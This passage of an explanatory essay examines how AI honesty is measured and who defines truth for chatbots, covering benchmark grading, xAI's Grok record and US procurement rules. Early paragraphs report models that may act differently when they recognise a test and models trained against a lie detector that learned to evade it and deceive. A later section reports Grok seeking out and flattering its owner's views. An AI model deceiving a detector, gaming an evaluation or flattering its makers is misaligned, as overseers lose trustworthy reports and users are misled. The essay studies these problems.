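People write the answer keys, choose the labels for probes and decide what counts as a lie. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined in Humanity's Last Exam. A model that answered one of those questions correctly and with high confidence would look overconfident. Language models used as graders also make errors. On a sample of 150 MASK examples, the automatic verdict agreed with a human check 86.4% of the time. If xAI's grader makes errors at a similar rate, the difference between 0.67% and 1.90% may mean very little.

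Without an answer key, researchers have to rely on signs of consistency, and a false set of beliefs can be consistent. The second LatGPT, which sincerely believes that the Earth stands still, would do well on most of these tests. It would give the same answer under pressure as when asked neutrally. It could assign a probability of 0.01 to the Earth moving and 0.99 to it standing still, which correctly sum to 1. Its belief would not change, so its Martingale Score would be zero, and a probe would show that it represents its answer as true. Only an accurate answer key or a new observation would reveal the mistake.

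Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In about 9% of cases in xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 said it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledges that the model may also have recognized tests without saying so. A dishonest model that recognized MASK could answer honestly there and lie elsewhere. An honest model could recognize it too, so recognition alone doesn't show that a good score is misleading, but it does make the score weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

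A measure can also stop working once developers train against it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) states that honesty training reduces deception, and measures the result on MASK. When training Grok 4.20, xAI used a language model to judge outputs for harmful tendencies such as deception, and lowered the reward when the judge found them. This may make a model more honest in general, or it may teach the model to avoid only the kinds of lie that the judge detects. If MASK's grader detects the same kinds, the score will improve either way. Scale Labs keeps its scenarios private to reduce this problem, but a private test can still resemble the training.

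He and colleagues suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective, in part to test the measure further. A model could most easily get a perfect score by never changing its mind, so a developer would have to reward accuracy as well. Models can also learn to game probes used in training. In 2025 Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave helped train models with a lie detector that reads activations. In some setups the models learned to evade it and deceived more than 85% of the time. With a more accurate detector, or tighter limits on how far training could change the model, they learned to be honest. A good detector can therefore help in training, but developers then need a different one to check the result.

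A failed test doesn't always stop a release. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, xAI's criterion for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9%, and xAI released it anyway, explaining that it was meant for programming and that few people would use it as a general assistant. By contrast, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests reportedly found more deception.

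## Who sets the standard when the truth is disputed

xAI chose both the pass mark for Grok's honesty test and the rules for grading it. Companies also write the instructions that govern how a model handles questions people disagree about, and since 2025 the US government, as a large customer, has set terms of its own. They all claim to want the truth, but they differ on what a model should do when people dispute it.

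### Four definitions

xAI has published Grok's system prompts since May 2025. One of the first told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", that it did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and that its core beliefs were truth-seeking and neutrality, according to TechYes. Prompts from July 2025 encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In a third-party copy, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), Grok may also ignore a user who tries to force a certain format or a partisan answer on a subjective political question.

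Anyone who tells a model to distrust mainstream sources has already made a judgment about evidence. Discounting those sources heavily will make the model less accurate on a subject where they are right nine times in ten, and more accurate where they are usually wrong.

The US definition comes from the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It covers only language models that the federal government buys. The order gives examples of what it is meant to stop, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

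The order has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

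OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for ChatGPT, has had a section called "Seek the truth together" since early 2025. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* quotes the Spec as counting deliberate omissions as lies if they would materially change the user's understanding. The Spec also allows ChatGPT to stay neutral on topics that some people consider morally wrong, because the aim is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules against lying and in favour of an objective point of view as "user-level", so a user can ask ChatGPT to play a liar or argue one side. OpenAI was still citing the objectivity rule in early 2026.

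Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, treats honesty and truth-seeking as parts of good character. It says Claude should not tell even white lies, and should examine convenient conclusions at least as hard as inconvenient ones. On divisive political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its own opinions to itself. This reticence applies only where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

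All four definitions ask for factual accuracy and reject a hidden agenda. Each also leaves an important judgment to somebody.

| Definition | On contested questions | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's 2025 prompts | Reach an independent view, which may be politically incorrect | Which sources to distrust, and when a claim is well substantiated |
| US executive order | Stay nonpartisan unless the user asks otherwise | Which information is reliable, and which ideas are dogma |
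| OpenAI's Model Spec | Describe several perspectives from an objective standpoint | Which perspectives and what context to include |
| Anthropic's constitution | Hold back opinions, but not clear facts | Which disagreements are reasonable |

The definition alone doesn't settle these judgments. A climate scientist and a sceptic could both accept Anthropic's rule but disagree about whether it requires Claude to be balanced or blunt. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, that choosing the "important context" for an answer can itself be controversial.

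### From an order to a contract

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the head of the White House budget office, told agencies how to check whether vendors comply with the order. Agencies must ask each vendor for a usage policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They should also make compliance a condition of payment. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It includes no list of truths or common test, so most of the checking depends on documents that vendors write about themselves.

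The Energy Department went further in May 2026 with a contract clause in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The clause defines a truth-seeking system as one "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". If a contractor fails to correct a material breach in time, the department can withhold payment or stop using parts of the system.

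The same clause bars a system from systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This can conflict with accuracy. For example, the belief that astronauts never landed on the Moon is a viewpoint, and a system that answers accurately will systematically disfavour it.

One test the clause calls for, the prompt-pair test, has the same weakness. A tester might ask a model for speeches praising a Republican senator and a Democratic senator, then compare them. This can detect a double standard without anyone deciding which senator is better. But if one senator has a fraud conviction, a model that describes both records accurately will look biased, while one that omits the conviction will pass.

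The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, rewrote its own clause twice in 2026. Its March draft (*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026) named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma. It also let the government test models with its own benchmarks, which it could keep secret. The June draft dropped that example but imposed a stricter duty, requiring contractors to "ensure" that a model followed the principles instead of making commercial efforts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor.

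After more than 75 comments, the version issued on 28 September requires much less of contractors. They must make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The ban on embedding partisan judgments is gone, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time. The clause becomes mandatory in new GSA contracts for such systems on 19 October 2026.

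Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thinks the changes show that the original requirement was technically and contractually unworkable (quoted in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). A duty to try to be accurate was easier to write into a contract than a duty to be neutral.

### Grok's record in 2025

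In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. In May, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts.

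In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a set of prompt instructions, including one to be blunt and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct". xAI had promised openness, but Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the history of the prompts it had published.

Another problem appeared within days, in the newly released Grok 4. When users asked its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's first. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and that, because xAI made it, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports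 that the company called the old behaviour wrong for a truth-seeking AI.

This case is more worrying than the earlier ones for anyone who hopes that truth can replace the opinions of an AI's makers. If xAI's account is right, Grok inferred whose approval mattered without anyone telling it to agree with Musk. The imaginary AI that learns to report what its trainers will believe about the diamond does much the same.

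In November, Grok told users that Musk would beat Mike Tyson in a fight and was a better role model than Jesus. Musk blamed manipulative prompts. Kirschenbaum (2026) notes in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* that others suspected its training had rewarded flattery. He argues that Grok is dangerous because of where it operates. X users ask it whether posts about breaking news are true, and its replies circulate like any other post. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December, Grok spent hours giving a false name for the man who had taken a gun from one of the attackers. That may have been an ordinary mistake about a confusing story, but many people were using Grok to check the story.

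xAI's defenders can fairly say that its rivals have embarrassing records too, as the order's examples show, and that it admitted several faults and changed the prompts within days. Of the major companies that TechYes checked in May 2025, only xAI and Anthropic had made their system prompts public. SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, still lists a public collection of Grok's prompts. But a prompt is only the last layer of instruction. The choice of training text and the ratings that shape a model's answers can have a larger effect, and publishing prompts doesn't reveal them.

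### Whether America is on stolen land

In February 2026 Musk posted screenshots of four chatbots answering whether America is on stolen land, and praised Grok 4.20 as "The only AI that doesn't equivocate." Fox News reported that Grok said no, ChatGPT's short answer was yes, Claude ultimately said yes and Gemini called the matter complex. Landymore, in *Elon Musk Boasts That Grok Says America Isn’t Built on Stolen Land*, describes Claude's answer differently, saying that it called the question contested and set out both sides.

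An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok was "engineered to pursue maximum truth", and that every other major model "has been lobotomized by the woke mind virus". Grok's own answer is a better defence. It said that the United States is "not simply" on stolen land, and called the phrase a modern slogan that oversimplifies a history of migration, treaties, war and population collapse. A good answer to a loaded question often starts by rejecting its terms. On this reading, though, Grok was qualifying the claim, so Musk was wrong to praise it for not equivocating.

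Landymore calls the answer a blatant lie, because settlers killed, enslaved and displaced Native Americans. He also reports that when his publication, Futurism, asked Grok the same question, Grok answered that the country was "largely built" on Indigenous lands, many of them acquired by what many scholars describe as theft, coercion or treaty violation. One repeat proves little, but in xAI's own sycophancy test Grok 4.20 often gave different answers to users with opposite opinions, so a screenshot of one answer is poor evidence of what such a system consistently treats as true.

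The question combines several smaller ones.

| Part of the question | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the United States take particular lands in breach of its own treaties? | History | Treaties, signatures, court records |
| How much land did it acquire by purchase, by agreement and by force? | History | Records, with gaps and disputed cases |
| Is taking land theft if the taker's law permits it? | Definition | A stated choice of meaning |
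| Does "America" mean all of the land or much of it? | Definition | A stated choice of meaning |
| How wrong was it, and what do Americans owe now? | Judgment | Moral argument, perhaps including moral facts |

An objective standard can settle much of the history, and the Black Hills of South Dakota are a clear example. Under an 1868 treaty, the Sioux could give up reservation land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. In 1877 Congress took the hills based on an agreement that about a tenth had signed, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation. A chatbot that denied this would be wrong, as would one that claimed the United States took every acre by force.

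A standard could also be used to mark down one of Grok's supporting claims, that every square inch of habitable land had changed hands several times long before 1492. Madeira is a counterexample, since it had no inhabitants until the Portuguese settled it in about 1420. Even if the claim were true, it would show that conquest was common, which doesn't make taking land any less a theft.

Whether the word "stolen" fits depends on the definition of theft as well as the history. In 1823 the Supreme Court held that tribes had a right to occupy their land but not full title to it. Only some seizures count as theft if the word means taking what the taker's own courts recognize as someone else's property. Far more count if it means taking by force or fraud what other people hold and live on. An examiner who marks "yes" or "no" as correct has chosen a definition and probably a moral view too.

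In 2023 Musk proposed a better rule, which was to answer such questions conditionally. A model could give the history and then say which answer follows from each meaning of "stolen". The unqualified answers in the other comparisons that month break this rule more clearly. Asked for a yes or no on whether Trump was right to attack Iran, Grok said yes and ChatGPT said no, while Claude and Gemini declined to choose. Facts about the attack bear on that question, but answering it also requires a judgment about what is right. The July 2025 prompt had allowed Grok to refuse this kind of forced choice.

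Independent measurement doesn't settle which company handles these questions best. Fox News cites an early 2025 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that placed Grok close behind Gemini for low political bias, but the report predates Grok 4.20 by a year. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. That figure comes from a test OpenAI designed, and it depends on what the test can detect.

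### The case for a central standard

Evans and colleagues, who proposed the rule against negligent falsehoods, wanted institutions to apply it. Some would test AI systems before release, and others would judge complaints afterwards.

The best argument for bodies that judge whether AI systems tell the truth is that most users can't check what a chatbot tells them. Few people test their own medicines, so they rely on a regulator that can demand data and punish false claims. This also helps honest companies, because dishonest rivals can't undercut them. A regulator could easily judge a case in which a shopping assistant claims a phone has 5G when it doesn't. One system may give the same false answer to millions of people, so correcting it could do more good than correcting one person.

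The main danger is capture. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could take over the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. They argue that early standards matter a great deal because later ones may be modeled on them. A captured body is worse than a careless one because its mistakes all favor the same side and every company has to train its models to repeat them.

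The US rules are a mild version of such a standard, since a company can lose a federal contract but still sell to everyone else. But developers have reason not to maintain two versions of a model, so a large buyer's terms can affect what other users get. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears that officials could refuse to work with a company by deciding that some content is "ideological", a word that means different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the final clause leaves less room for political misuse than earlier drafts, but an administration could still interpret it broadly to push an agenda.

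Appeals to "truth" can also obscure a policy choice. An IAPP analysis by Cobun Zweifel-Keegan describes a draft executive order under which US regulation of AI "must prioritize truth". The draft said that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might lead models to produce "false results". Suppose a model accurately predicts that 8% of borrowers in one group and 12% in another will default. Requiring a bank to adjust those predictions would make them less accurate, but a rule about whom the bank must lend to would not change their accuracy. Whether that lending rule is a good one is a question of fairness.

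Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. Examiners have good reason to keep test questions private, since developers may train on published ones, but outsiders then cannot check the answer key. The June draft's requirement to reveal the benchmarks behind an accusation of bias was a sensible compromise, though it would not have helped a company that changed its model out of caution before anyone accused it. It would also help to have several competing examiners, publish old questions and allow appeals. The safest remedy is to limit the standard to claims that people on different sides can check in the same way, such as doses, product features and the text of treaties, although that would leave out most of the questions people argue about.

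### Truth-seeking as something people do

In a 2025 paper on what he calls a "philosophic turn" for AI agents, the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus worries that the designers of AI will steer the people who rely on it for decisions. He proposes systems that, like Socrates, ask questions and raise objections so that people reach their own conclusions, rather than systems that deliver verdicts.

Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn't seek truth, people do* draws on the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill to make a similar case. Mill argued that silencing an opinion does harm whether it is true, partly true or false, because even a false opinion makes people better understand the reasons for their own views. The institute, which funds and trains people who build AI, would therefore judge an AI by whether it helps people challenge one another. It prefers arrangements like X's Community Notes to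 systems that act as an oracle. On Community Notes, users write corrections to posts, and a note appears once people with different viewpoints rate it helpful.

The best argument for this approach is that it can correct the examiner's errors. In 1867 Mill asked Parliament to give women the vote on the same terms as men, and lost. A body that judged claims about women's abilities by accepted opinion would have marked him wrong. British women won equal voting rights only in 1928, after decades of argument in which his opponents had to state and defend their reasons. The second LatGPT also needs critics.

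The main difficulty is that open argument can be slow, while some mistakes do harm immediately. A patient who asks about a dose tonight cannot wait for a debate to finish. The Cosmos Institute says that false beliefs tend to collapse eventually, but concedes that this can take centuries and that social media can spread falsehoods so effectively that rebuttals never catch up. Community Notes can be slow too, and because a note needs support from different sides, a true correction may never appear if one side refuses to accept it.

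An AI that only asks questions still carries its designer's influence, because it has to choose which objections to raise. If a user doubts that the Earth is round, a Socratic assistant could ask why ships disappear hull first over the horizon, or why the ground looks flat. The first question suggests a round Earth and the second a flat one. Users can guard against this influence by consulting assistants from several companies, but this helps less if those assistants overlook the same things.

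The two approaches can be used for different questions. A central body could penalize a model for inventing a treaty, while people argue with AI's help about what counts as theft and what the country owes. Somebody would still have to decide which approach to use for each question, and people who disagree about an answer often disagree about that too. For example, Landymore treats the theft as an obvious fact, while Grok's answer in Musk's screenshot treated it as a slogan.
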